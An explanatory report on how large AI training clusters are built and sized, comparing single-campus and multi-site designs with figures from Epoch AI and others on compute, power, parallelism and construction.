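# Building a very large AI system as one machine: single-site data centres and their physical limits

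## How many chips train one model

A large AI model consists mainly of parameters, numbers that a computer adjusts repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well. For a language model, the data are tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and developers now use many trillions of them. Engineers measure the arithmetic involved in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps databases on AI hardware, estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

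This work is done on GPUs, chips that perform thousands of such operations at once. A GPU of Nvidia's GB200 generation can do at most 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and training achieves only part of that peak, a share called utilisation. At 30% utilisation, a single GPU would need about 10,000 years to train Grok 4. Developers want the result within months, so they divide the work among many chips. Epoch AI's records list 800 GPUs for a Google model in 2016 and 16,384 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, said the model was the company's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*.

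In the usual training method, all these chips must finish one small adjustment to the model before any of them can begin the next, so developers gather them on one site and wire them to work as a single computer. The computer's size is limited by its electricity supply, cooling, wiring, signal delays and the rate at which its parts break. Some of these limits come from physics and others from engineering, money or time, and it isn't obvious in advance which one a builder will reach first.

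### A bigger machine or more machines

Vertical scaling means replacing a computer with one that has more processors and memory, all in one box and under one operating system, so that every processor can access all of the memory. Horizontal scaling means adding more computers of the same size and connecting them with a network.

A very large AI system is built almost entirely by horizontal scaling, which means adding more processors and servers rather than making each one bigger. A processor can't simply grow, because chip factories can print only so large a piece of silicon at a time, and Nvidia's current GPU already joins two such pieces in one package. More arithmetic therefore requires more packages, each with its own memory, and soon more servers, each with its own operating system. The site resembles a single machine because all the servers train one model. Each step produces one new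 set of parameters, and every server needs that result before it can go on, so software and cabling have to connect and coordinate the servers.

### From the GPU to the campus

The smallest unit is the GPU together with its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in stacks a few millimetres from the processor. A GB200-generation GPU has 192 GB of HBM and can read it at about 8 TB per second, based on the per-stack figures in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (Nesov, 2026).

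Each compute tray is a server with four GPUs and its own CPUs and network ports. Eighteen trays make up a rack, which Nvidia sells as the GB200 NVL72, with 72 GPUs and close to 14 TB of HBM. Nvidia's NVLink cables and switches connect every GPU in the rack to every other, fast enough that software can treat the 72 almost as one chip. Engineers call such a group a scale-up domain.

Data travel more slowly between racks than within them. Each tray has four outward ports of 400 gigabits per second, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, a 2025 analysis of a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run. Cables run from these ports to tiers of switches, forming a scale-out network that connects the racks in a building. Optical fibre connects the buildings on a campus, which may also share a power supply and cooling plant. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several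 neighbouring buildings in this way.

One copy of a frontier model can be too large for the memory of the lower levels. Nesov estimates that the largest models of 2026 have around 10 trillion parameters (a guess from hardware constraints, since developers rarely publish the number). At one byte per parameter, the parameters alone take up 10 TB, the full memory of more than fifty GPUs, and the training run needs more memory for intermediate results.

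### One training step

Training repeats a short cycle, the step, and each step uses one batch of tokens.

A training step begins with the forward pass. Each token enters the model as a row of numbers, which each layer multiplies by a matrix of parameters. The last layer predicts the next token. The computer compares this prediction with the actual next token and records the error.

The backward pass runs through the layers in reverse and computes the gradient, which measures how much a slight change in each parameter would change the error. This takes twice the arithmetic of the forward pass, because each matrix multiplication in the forward pass requires two of the same size in the backward pass (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024, *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*). One produces the gradient for the layer's own parameters, and the other produces the error signal for the layer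 before it.

A useful rule follows. On the forward pass each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which Epoch AI counts as two FLOP. The backward pass adds four. So

total training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where "parameters" means the ones that a token actually passes through. The hypothetical 10-gigawatt run gives a check on the rule. Epoch AI imagines a model with 4 trillion active parameters and 2,000 trillion tokens, and six times their product is 4.8 × 10²⁸, close to the 5 × 10²⁸ that the analysis states.

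Next comes the exchange between GPUs. Suppose that four GPUs each hold a complete copy of the model, a replica, and that each has processed a quarter of the batch. Each now has a gradient that reflects only its own quarter. They need the sum of all four, and the operation that gives every GPU this sum is the all-reduce. A common method has two rounds:

1. The GPUs cut their gradients into four pieces and pass partial sums around, until each GPU holds the finished total for one piece.
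2. They pass the finished pieces around, until each GPU holds all four.

In each round a GPU receives three pieces out of four, so over both rounds it receives one and a half times the size of the gradient. For N GPUs the factor is 2(N − 1)/N. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph show that no scheme in which the GPUs pass on partial sums can do better. At least N − 1 messages must arrive before any GPU can have the full total, and each of the other N − 1 GPUs then needs at least one more. The factor is 1.5 for four GPUs and just under 2 for a hundred thousand, so the volume of data per GPU hardly rises as the machine grows. (The time that the messages take is another matter.)

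The step ends with the parameter update, in which the computer moves every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error. Engineers often do this between the two rounds of the all-reduce, so that each GPU updates only the parameters whose gradient totals it holds, then sends the new parameters to the other GPUs instead of gradients. Epoch AI's hypothetical run would repeat this cycle about 1.8 million times, with a new batch each time, at a little under five seconds per cycle. In synchronous training, every replica must finish a step before any can start the next, so the slowest replica determines how long each step takes.

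### Four ways to split the work

Each GPU can hold a full copy of the model only if the model fits in a single GPU's memory. Larger models require other ways of dividing the work, which a toy model can illustrate. It has four layers, each an 8 × 8 matrix of 64 parameters, for a total of 256. Each token is a row of eight numbers, the batch holds eight tokens, and four GPUs share the work.

Data parallelism splits the batch across GPUs. Each GPU stores all 256 parameters and processes two tokens, and the GPUs all-reduce their gradients once at the end of the step.

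Tensor parallelism splits every layer across the GPUs. Each GPU stores a 16-parameter strip of each layer's matrix and works on all eight tokens. A strip covers only two of the eight inputs, so each GPU can compute only part of each output. The GPUs have to add up their parts at every layer before the calculation can continue.

Pipeline parallelism splits the model by layer. The first GPU stores layer one, the second stores layer two, and so on, and each passes its results to the next. If the four GPUs processed the batch as a single block, three would be idle at any moment, so engineers divide it into portions. With four portions of two tokens each, the forward pass takes seven time slots and each GPU works in four of them, leaving it idle 43% of the time. Using more, smaller portions reduces the idle time.

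Expert parallelism needs a model with several alternative matrices, called experts, in each layer and a small router that picks one of them for each token. With four experts per layer, the toy model has 1,024 parameters, but each token still passes through only 256. Each GPU stores one expert from every layer. Tokens travel to the GPU that holds their expert, and the results travel back. Many recent models have this sparse design. DeepSeek v3 has 671 billion parameters and uses roughly one in eighteen of them for each token.

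| Form | What it splits | Parameters per GPU | Numbers each GPU receives per step | When the GPUs communicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | the batch | 256 of 256 | 384 | once, at the end of the step |
| Tensor | each layer's width | 64 of 256 | 384 | at every layer |
| Pipeline | the stack of layers | 64 of 256 | up to 128 | at each hand-over between layers |
| Expert | the set of experts | 256 of 1,024 | about 192, if the router spreads tokens evenly | twice per layer in each direction |

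Data and tensor parallelism tie at 384 only because the toy model has eight of everything. Traffic grows with the number of parameters in data parallelism and with the number of tokens in tensor parallelism. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph find that, for a given number of GPUs, total traffic is lowest when each GPU's multiplication has equal numbers of inputs, outputs and tokens. Real training runs combine different kinds of parallelism partly for this reason.

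The timing of communication between chips matters at least as much as its volume. Tensor parallelism communicates at every layer, so any delay recurs throughout every step, and engineers usually keep that traffic inside the scale-up domain. Data parallelism needs only one exchange per step, part of which can overlap with the backward pass, so it is the natural way to split work across racks and buildings.

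Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also argue that the list is complete, at least for the matrix multiplications that make up most of the work. A single matrix multiplication can be split only by dividing the tokens or the matrix. Otherwise, a developer can only give different multiplications to different GPUs, either by layer or by expert. This limits the size of a single run, because the number of GPUs is the product of four factors, one for each way of dividing the work, and these are capped by the batch size, the width of the layers, the number of layers and the number of experts. To use ten times as many chips in one run, a developer has to increase that product tenfold. The obvious way is to enlarge the batch, but beyond the critical batch size, extra tokens in a step bring little benefit.

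### A one-gigawatt site

Epoch AI's figures for 10 GW scale down easily to 1 GW, about the size of the largest sites of 2026. A GB200 NVL72 rack draws 132 kW. Epoch AI adds 10% for network equipment and other computing hardware outside the servers, then multiplies by 1.35 for cooling and electrical losses, which gives 196 kW of site power per rack.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
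| Racks | 1 GW ÷ 196 kW | about 5,100 |
| GPUs | 5,100 × 72 | about 370,000 |
| Peak rate | 5,100 × 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second | about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP per second |
| Training run | peak rate × 30% × 100 days | about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

If one replica of the model filled ten racks (an arbitrary but not absurd figure), the site would hold 510 replicas of 720 GPUs each. It would use tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism within each replica and data parallelism across all 510.

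The total in the last row of the table is uncertain. Utilisation in Epoch AI's database of past runs ranges from 17% to 55%, which would put the total between 2.7 and 8.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The peak rate assumes 8-bit arithmetic, and a run in 16-bit arithmetic would have half of it. The 1 GW here covers the whole site, which leaves about 740 MW for the computing equipment. If a developer quotes 1 GW of IT power, meaning the computing equipment alone, the same method gives nearly 6,900 racks and close to half a million GPUs. The total also assumes a 100-day run, but a run can last longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, so a developer short of chips has some room to train for longer instead, though rivals will keep releasing models in the meantime.

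With 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a developer could train a model with about 1.3 trillion active parameters on about 640 trillion tokens, based on the rule of six and Epoch AI's assumption of 500 tokens per active parameter. Meta trained Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest model whose training details Epoch AI knew in 2025, on a little over 30 trillion tokens.

Such a run would be ten times larger than Grok 4's, but Grok 4 is probably no longer the right comparison. The Epoch AI overview that lists it as the largest known run may well have missed recent ones, because its data-centre ranking is out of date. It lists the largest site at 700,000 H100-equivalents (an H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, an older GPU), while Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, lists Colossus 2 in Memphis as the largest, at 1.5 million. Nesov estimates the training compute of the largest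 models of 2026 at about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP and thinks Anthropic's Mythos 5 is probably one of them, but this is an informal estimate on a web forum and depends on many assumptions.

The chip count for GPT-6 Astra allows a rough test of whether it is plausible. A hundred thousand GB200 GPUs, running for 100 days at 30% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, would perform 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The exact match is luck, because the duration, the utilisation and the precision are all borrowed from Epoch AI's example and OpenAI's real values could differ by a factor of two or more. Still, it makes Nesov's order of magnitude believable. (PC Gamer's article speaks of 100,000 server racks, which can't be right. That many racks would need almost 20 GW.)

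On this estimate, the 1 GW site could handle a training run nearly four times the size of the largest so far. Epoch AI finds that training compute at the frontier has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate the largest runs would reach this size in about ten months. PC Gamer reports plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online for OpenAI's next models, which would draw about 1.1 GW in GB200 racks.

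### One run or many copies

A site that could use all its chips for one training run usually doesn't. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest site of December 2025 could complete more than twenty runs the size of GPT-4's in a month, and noted that bigger sites let laboratories run more experiments as well as larger final runs. A site's capacity therefore limits how large a run there can be, but actual runs are often well below that limit.

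Serving a finished model to users requires even less coordination between racks. The parameters no longer change, so there are no gradients to add up and the copies of the model don't need to stay synchronised. A model of 10 trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up 5 TB, which fits in a single GB200 rack with more than half of its memory to spare. The same 5,100 racks that would train one model could then run about 5,100 separate copies, each answering many requests at once. If a rack fails, only one copy stops, and the racks don't have to be at the same site.

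Very large numbers of AI systems can run without any very large machine. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion AI agents (programs in which a model carries out tasks by itself) that could soon exist if they run on cheap models. That many agents may do an enormous amount of work, but they do not add up to a bigger model, because each one still runs on parameters from a training run.

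Modern training mixes the two patterns. In reinforcement learning, copies of the model attempt tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer trains the model on the results. The attempts are independent of one another, so they can run almost anywhere, as can the generation of synthetic training text. Epoch AI expects much of the computing in a real 10-gigawatt system to go to such work. It sized its example for pure pretraining, in which every GPU takes part in every gradient step, because that strains the connections most.

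## Three views on how to build a very large AI system

If reinforcement learning and serving can run almost anywhere, a developer with several gigawatts of capacity has to decide how much of it to put in one place. Developers and their critics give roughly three answers. Some want a single campus, as large as land and electricity allow. Others want several campuses that train one model together over private fibre. A third group, whose members agree on little else, thinks it is a mistake to build an ever-larger synchronised machine.

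Few companies fit only one of these views. SpaceX, Meta and OpenAI build enormous single campuses but have also planned to train across several, while Microsoft packs each of its linked sites as densely as it can. Much of the disagreement between builders is about which approach to try first and when to switch.

### One campus, as large as possible

The rocket company SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026 and now runs it as SpaceXAI. SpaceX told investors in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in June before it sold shares to the public, that it was the first to deploy "a coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster". "Coherent" here means, roughly, that all the GPUs can work on one training run. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) used the word in this sense in *xAI's Colossus 2* when they called Colossus 1, in Memphis, the largest single coherent cluster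 in operation. They excluded Google because it trains across several data centres.

SpaceX argues that coherence across a whole cluster makes both training and inference (running a finished model) "more efficient, stable, and higher-fidelity", which leads to better models. It also believes that the main constraints on AI are now physical: chip manufacturing, data-centre construction and power generation. It expects whoever controls these to lead. A company that owns its site and does much of the construction itself can build quickly, and SpaceX says it brought the first part of Colossus II online in 91 days.

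These are the claims of a company selling its shares, and "higher-fidelity" training has no standard meaning. The gigawatt of June 2026 seems to have been the sum of two sites, because SpaceX gives about 1.0 GW of computing power for Colossus and Colossus II together in the same document. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* puts the older site at 340 MW of IT power, which would leave about 660 MW for the newer one if both figures count the same equipment.

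Epoch AI sets out the engineering reasons more fully, although its analysis mostly defends linked sites. Each long link adds a possible point of failure, and in synchronous training a failure anywhere can stop the whole run. Engineers also find it harder to schedule work, keep sites in step and save checkpoints, the copies of the training state from which a run restarts after a failure. A developer that builds in several states also has to deal with several sets of permits and find skilled workers in each place.

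Perhaps the best argument for a single campus is that it keeps the developer's options open. Any training method that works across distant sites also works on one campus, but some methods work only on one campus. Tensor parallelism, for example, exchanges data at every layer, which is practical over a few metres of cable but not over hundreds of kilometres. If researchers found a much better training method that needed this sort of constant exchange throughout the machine, a developer with one campus could adopt it, but a developer with ten linked sites could run it only within each site. The value of keeping this option depends on how likely such a discovery is. Epoch AI notes that current trends run the other way, towards synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

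SpaceX itself has had trouble linking distant sites. It had planned to train its most advanced Grok models on three facilities together, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting. But it ran into delays between Colossus 1 and two campuses more than ten miles away, which ageing network equipment made worse. It then rented Colossus 1 to a competitor.

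Distance alone can hardly have caused the problem, so the problem is weak evidence for building on a single campus. A signal in optical fibre takes about 5 microseconds per kilometre, or about 80 microseconds for ten miles, while one step of a very large training run can last several seconds. Even thousands of such trips in each step would take only a fraction of a second. Old or low-bandwidth links are a more likely cause, as is the mixture of faster and slower chips at Colossus 1. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* attributes the problem to this mixture, which would have slowed a run even with every chip in one hall.

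The other builders' reasons have less to do with synchronisation. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced several multi-gigawatt clusters in July 2025, one of which could grow to 5 GW. In posts quoted by TweakTown, he promised "by far the greatest compute per researcher". Compute per researcher depends on Meta's total number of chips, and a researcher who needs a thousand GPUs for an experiment can run it equally well at a site in Louisiana or one in Ohio.

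OpenAI has agreed to lease a campus on the site of a former uranium enrichment plant in Ohio, with 4.25 GW at first and perhaps 8 GW later. Gulf News' *OpenAI to lease massive new AI data centre in US* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who called it "a huge site, with enough computing power to help millions of people use AI". But serving users is the work that least needs a single site, and electricity may better explain the choice of location. SoftBank and its subsidiary SB Energy, which owns the data centre, plan to build at least 10 GW of new generation to power it, and a developer with that much new supply has less reason to look for spare capacity elsewhere.

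### Several sites, run as one

Microsoft has made the fullest public case for linked sites. Its Fairwater data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta share a design. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes the private fibre network that connects them and will later connect other sites across the United States. Alistair Speirs, a general manager at the company, calls this "a network of sites supporting that one job".

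Microsoft attributes the distance between the two sites to the availability of land and power, which it says makes spreading the work out attractive and "at this point necessary". "You really need to make it so that you can train across multiple regions," says Mark Russinovich, the technology chief of its cloud business, Azure. He thinks the largest models already need more infrastructure than even two data centres can supply, and that nobody had faced this problem before because nobody had reached this scale.

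To keep its GPUs from sitting idle, Microsoft has reserved 120,000 miles of fibre for this network, so that training data doesn't have to wait behind other traffic. Some of the fibre is new, and some was bought years earlier. Each Fairwater building also has two storeys, which puts the racks closer together and shortens the cables between them. Microsoft wants to keep its chips close together for as long as the local power supply allows. Its announcement describes what the network should make possible, but names no model already trained across both sites.

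Google has more experience of training across sites, but over shorter distances. Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros (2024), in *Multi-Datacenter Training*, reported that Google had trained Gemini 1 Ultra across several data centres. They also described four Google campuses in Iowa and Nebraska, three about 15 miles apart and the fourth about 50 miles away, which they expected to form a gigawatt-scale training cluster by 2026. The writers, who track data-centre construction at the firm SemiAnalysis, thought single-site training was reaching a breaking point because of construction times, permits, regulation and power supply, none of which is a limit on the computer itself.

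Meta's Prometheus, in Ohio, falls between a campus and a network. Meta calls it one cluster, but *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026) counts 27 data centres on six campuses. Five of the campuses are within 6 km of one another, and the sixth is 75 to 80 km away. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes an extra layer of switches that joins the buildings and can join whole regions, at 16 to 48 petabits per second between each pair. The lower figure equals the combined speed of 40,000 of the 400-gigabit ports on Nvidia's compute trays.

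Bandwidth is still not uniform across such a system. In Meta's design, the network inside a building or region can typically send about four and a half times as much data towards this upper layer as the connecting links can carry. Software therefore has to keep most traffic local, and the system behaves as one machine only for work that engineers have divided to allow this.

Kan and colleagues attribute the layout of Prometheus to the difficulty of powering and cooling hundreds of megawatts in one place. On a podcast that Epoch AI quotes, Zuckerberg similarly said that Meta would probably build "bigger clusters than we currently can if we could get the energy". So Meta seems to have spread Prometheus out because it had to. The difficulty may be temporary, since Meta is now putting up buildings of 400 MW each at its Louisiana campus, which suggests that the limit is engineering and time rather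 than physics.

Much of the case for linked sites is about how much power electricity companies can supply at one location. When Epoch AI looked for American gas power plants with capacity to spare, the best location it found had about 800 MW spare. A developer that can use 300 MW in one state and 800 MW in another has many more sites to choose from than one that needs 5 GW in one place.

Smaller contracts also suit the utilities. To supply a very large customer, a utility has to invest in new lines and perhaps new power plants, and it loses money if demand for AI falls or the developer goes bankrupt. It could replace a 300 MW customer far more easily than a 5 GW one. The owner of a network can also keep adding sites, whereas a campus eventually runs out of land or nearby transmission capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the fibre and switches for a 10 GW network would add less than 1% to the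 cost of building the data centres, so the financial difference between a network and a campus depends mostly on how soon the chips have power.

Epoch AI treats the two approaches as stages. It expects developers to prefer a single campus, of up to about 1 GW, while they can get the electricity. It expects them to link sites once they want more than 10 GW in total. OpenAI's plan for 4.25 GW in Ohio falls between those figures, and Epoch AI made no firm prediction for that range.

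### Doubts about an ever-larger machine

Some people object to building very large AI systems at all, but their reasons have little in common, so a good reply to one objection may not answer the others.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written at length on the economics of AI, expects the returns on computing power to fall. Language models do improve with more computing power, but he reads the published trends as showing that each further improvement requires multiplying that power, so costs rise much faster than benefits. By this argument, it hardly matters whether the next machine stands on one campus or ten, because either way the developer pays many times more for a gain that users may barely notice. But a small gain can still be worth a very large sum to someone. For example, a developer that expects its next model to take over much of the developer's own research will accept a price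 that no ordinary customer would.

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, rejects language models as the route to human-level intelligence. He argues that a system trained to predict text learns too little about how the physical world behaves, however large it grows, and that researchers should build systems that learn from video and other sensory data to predict what will happen next. If he is right, developers are spending billions on the wrong kind of model, though not necessarily on the wrong kind of computer. Training on video also consists largely of multiplying matrices. The models LeCun has in mind might need as many synchronised GPUs as language models do, or more, but nobody will know until someone has built a large one.

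The way developers now use their chips is a more direct challenge to the design of the machine. Kan and colleagues call reinforcement learning the most important way to improve models today. They say Meta can spread it around the world quite easily, while pretraining, the first and longest stage of learning from general data, can stay in one region. SpaceX plans to scatter its chips even more widely. It hopes to start launching satellites that carry AI chips as early as 2028, potentially millions of them in the end. Although SpaceX is the company that makes the most of coherence on the ground, it names inference as suitable work for the satellites, so it evidently doesn't think inference requires coherence.

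A data centre that disappoints as a training machine can evidently still be very valuable as a collection of computers. SpaceX reportedly couldn't make Colossus 1 work for training Grok, yet Anthropic took all of its capacity and pays $1.25 billion a month for it, according to The Next Web. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic uses it for inference.

Suppose that a developer has 5 GW of GPUs and uses a fifth of its computing for pretraining. A synchronised 1 GW machine running all year could do all of that pretraining, and the other 4 GW could be located wherever electricity is cheap. Supporters of the larger machine can answer that time matters too. A run that takes the 1 GW machine 100 days would take 20 days if all 5 GW worked together without losses, and the GPUs could then turn to other work. For a company in a close race, saving 80 days may justify a good deal of extra engineering.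 The actual saving could be smaller, however, because a machine five times larger may be limited by the critical batch size.

So developers still need a synchronised machine, even as reinforcement learning and serving grow. That growth suggests they should size the machine for pretraining, and that the total gigawatts they own are a poor guide to how large it has to be.

### What outsiders can see

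The choice between one site and many also matters to governments or anyone else who might want to oversee the largest training runs, because a gigawatt site is hard to hide. Almost all its electricity turns into heat, which leaves through large cooling equipment that usually stands in the open. Epoch AI estimated the growth of Colossus 1 from satellite images and a model of its cooling equipment, together with company statements and regulatory filings. Kan and colleagues compared images of a Meta site in Iowa from May 2025 and May 2026, and saw a gigawatt of capacity under construction where there had been nothing. If a law or treaty ever provided for inspections, inspectors could also watch one campus more easily than dozens of small sites with the same total capacity. Some linked sites would still be visible, since each of the 23 in Epoch AI's imagined 10 GW network would draw at least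 300 MW. But satellite images can't show whether buried fibre joins them into one machine, and sites of a few megawatts, which might be enough for some reinforcement learning, could look like ordinary data centres. Even at a single campus, images show much more about capacity than about use, because the same racks can be used to train a new model one month and run models for customers the next.

### The facts in dispute

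A good part of the disagreement comes down to questions that measurement or calculation could answer, at least roughly.

- How much electricity can one site get, and how soon? The case for linked sites rests largely on the answer "not enough". If a single campus could have 10 GW within a few years, most of the reasons for linking would go.
- Does something inside the machine stop it from growing before the electricity runs out? Heat, wiring and memory are all candidates, and so is the critical batch size. Linking sites is no escape from that last limit, because a replica in another state enlarges the batch exactly as much as a replica in the next building.
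- How much does distance slow down a training step? Here the analysts contradict each other. Kan and colleagues write that the delay to a site 100 km away, at least 500 microseconds, forces Meta to use training methods in which distant sites don't wait for one another. Epoch AI calculates that sites strung along 4,800 km of fibre could wait for one another at every step and lengthen the training by no more than 5%.
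- How often do chips and long links fail, and how much of the machine stops when one of them does?
- What share of a developer's computing goes to work in which every GPU has to wait for all the others? Developers rarely publish this, although it determines how large the synchronised machine needs to be.
- How much better is a model after a run ten times larger, and is there enough good data for such a run? Ord's objection stands or falls with the answer.
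- Will developers still be training language models when today's construction projects are finished? LeCun's objection turns on this, and no measurement taken at a data centre can settle it.

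## The largest sites and what it takes to build them

Companies announce gigawatts of capacity years before the first GPU arrives, so their announcements are a poor guide to the size of the machines they have built. Epoch AI has the best public record of what is running. It tracks other large sites much as it tracked Colossus 1, using satellite images and official filings. Its analysts look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation.

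### From a photograph to a chip count

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how to estimate the number of chips at a site from its cooling equipment. The analysts infer how much heat one cooling unit can remove from the number and size of its fans. They multiply this by the number of units and allow for heat that doesn't come from the computers, which gives the site's IT power. They then divide the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network, to get the number of chips. At a Google building in Omaha, the analysts counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and calculated 210.5 MW of cooling. The water flow through the towers, listed in a permit, corresponds to about 212 MW.

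Epoch AI's model gave power figures between 77% and 118% of the other estimates available for comparison, and the analysts expect four in five of their power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. They once calculated 1.5 GW for Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of its size, because they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, has no external cooling equipment, so the analysts there rely on filings, chip efficiency and other people's reporting.

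### The record since 2024

In June 2026 Epoch AI published the sequence of record holders from August 2024. The last row of the table comes from a later edition of Epoch AI's directory, *Data centers*.

| Date | Largest site | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google Papillion | 80,000 |
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 |
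| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 |
| February 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 490,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 760,000 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 |

A line fitted to the points up to May rises 3.3-fold a year, so the record doubles every seven months. The rate could easily be different, because there are few points and each is uncertain. When Epoch AI varied the data at random within their likely errors, most of the results fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year, which correspond to doubling times of ten months and five months. The November figure is still close to the line, which reaches about 1.45 million when extended to the end of that month.

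Power has grown more slowly than computing capacity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest site's IT power doubles every ten months, and the difference between the two growth rates implies that these sites get about 40% more computing from each watt every year. This helps builders a good deal, because they have to size the buildings, cables and cooling for the power.

Colossus 2 has the highest estimated power, at 1,246 MW, followed by New Carlisle at 1,037 MW and OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, at 824 MW. The gap between the first two is smaller than the usual error in these estimates, although the Colossus 2 figure is firmer because SpaceX has published chip counts for the site. The largest site may not be the largest single machine, because Epoch AI counts buildings less than about 10 km apart as one data centre, whether or not a network joins them, and several companies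 may share the chips.

All these figures are Epoch AI's estimates of operating capacity. Its forecasts are much less reliable, as comparing the June list with the November directory shows. Fairwater Atlanta and Abilene reached their forecast sizes on time, but New Carlisle, due to reach about 820,000 H100-equivalents in June, got there in October, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*. Prometheus was forecast to have a million by October but still had 770,000 at the end of November. Epoch AI had expected a site at Cedar Rapids, Iowa, to become the largest in late 2027, but cut its forecast for the site from 3.7 million to 2.3 million in a single revision.

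Projects under construction don't seem large enough to keep the power record doubling every ten months. The largest in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is Fairwater Wisconsin, which is forecast to reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028. If nothing larger opens first, the record will have taken about twenty months to double. A faster project could still appear, since the list leaves out sites where construction hasn't begun.

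### Three sites of more than 4 GW

OpenAI's site in Ohio, Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana and SpaceX's proposed Colossus 3 in Arizona would each be several times larger than anything now running. All three still need approvals.

The 4.25 GW planned in Ohio is IT power, and the first phase should open in 2028, according to Plant Services' *Nvidia secures AI compute capacity at data center campus in Ohio*. Nvidia, which is helping to finance the site, holds the option on the other 3.75 GW. On 18 November, Pike County (2026) published draft terms with the developer, SB Energy, for up to seventeen buildings. The county would exempt each building from property tax for fifteen years in return for payments of up to $1.5 billion. It wants public comments before it signs. The federal government is rushing an environmental review of the power plant that would supply the site, according to Heatmap reporting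 relayed by Raw Story's *Trump alarms red state with power plant bombshell* (2026).

Hyperion is further along, since Meta is already building there, but the 5 GW in its announcements is a distant goal. Epoch AI forecasts 1,632 MW of IT power for 2028. In 2025 Louisiana's Public Service Commission approved three gas plants for the site, and the utility, Entergy, now wants to build seven more for an adjoining Meta data centre. WWNO's *Advocates cite lack of transparency, rising costs* (2026) reports that the commission agreed in April 2026 to decide within eight months and to skip competitive bidding. In August it overruled a judge who had recommended that Meta hand over evidence for its power demand and job forecasts. The commissioners are due to vote on 16 December, but *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that local groups have asked a court to block the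 vote, arguing that the commission adopted its fast-track procedure without telling the public.

Colossus 3 is the least certain. SpaceX's application, filed on 30 October through a company called Tombstone Resources, describes nine computing buildings on 747 acres, in four phases. SpaceX hopes to start work next spring. Arizona's attorney general asked the county to delay its decision, and the county supervisors refused in a letter of 1 December, according to KJZZ's *Cochise County supervisors reject AG Mayes' request to delay SpaceX data center* (2026). The planning commission is due to vote on 9 December. Approval would cover only the use of the land. The state's utility regulator would still have to approve the electricity contracts, and environmental, water and geological agencies would do their own reviews.

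The 6 GW figure for Colossus 3 appears to be the whole site's power demand. Epoch AI usually assumes that such a site needs 1.4 times its IT power, which would leave about 4.3 GW for the computers. That is almost exactly the size of OpenAI's first stage in Ohio.

### Steel, pipes and people

Microsoft has published unusually detailed quantities for the first part of Fairwater Wisconsin, on 315 acres. Scaling them to larger sites requires an estimate of Fairwater's power. Epoch AI's June list puts the Wisconsin site at about 450,000 H100-equivalents in April 2026. If the ratio of chips to power is the same as in Atlanta, where Microsoft uses the same design, that is about 370 MW of IT power. The last two columns assume that a larger site would need the same quantities per megawatt.

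| Material | Published for Wisconsin | Per GW of IT power | For 4.25 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 111,000 m² | 300,000 m² | 1.3 million m² |
| Foundation piles | 75 km | 200 km | 860 km |
| Structural steel | 12,000 tonnes | 32,000 tonnes | 140,000 tonnes |
| Medium-voltage underground cable | 193 km | 520 km | 2,200 km |
| Mechanical piping | 117 km | 320 km | 1,300 km |

The foundations have to be deep because a full rack weighs more than a tonne, and a Fairwater building has two floors of racks. Cables carry electricity across the site to the buildings, and most of the pipes carry cooling water.

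None of these quantities is near a physical limit. American mills make roughly 80 million tonnes of steel a year, and 140,000 tonnes would be less than 0.2% of that. Specialised equipment is harder to get. Manufacturers build large transformers and high-voltage switchgear to order in a few factories, and buyers often wait two years or more, so a developer must order them long before the building is ready, sometimes before the permits arrive.

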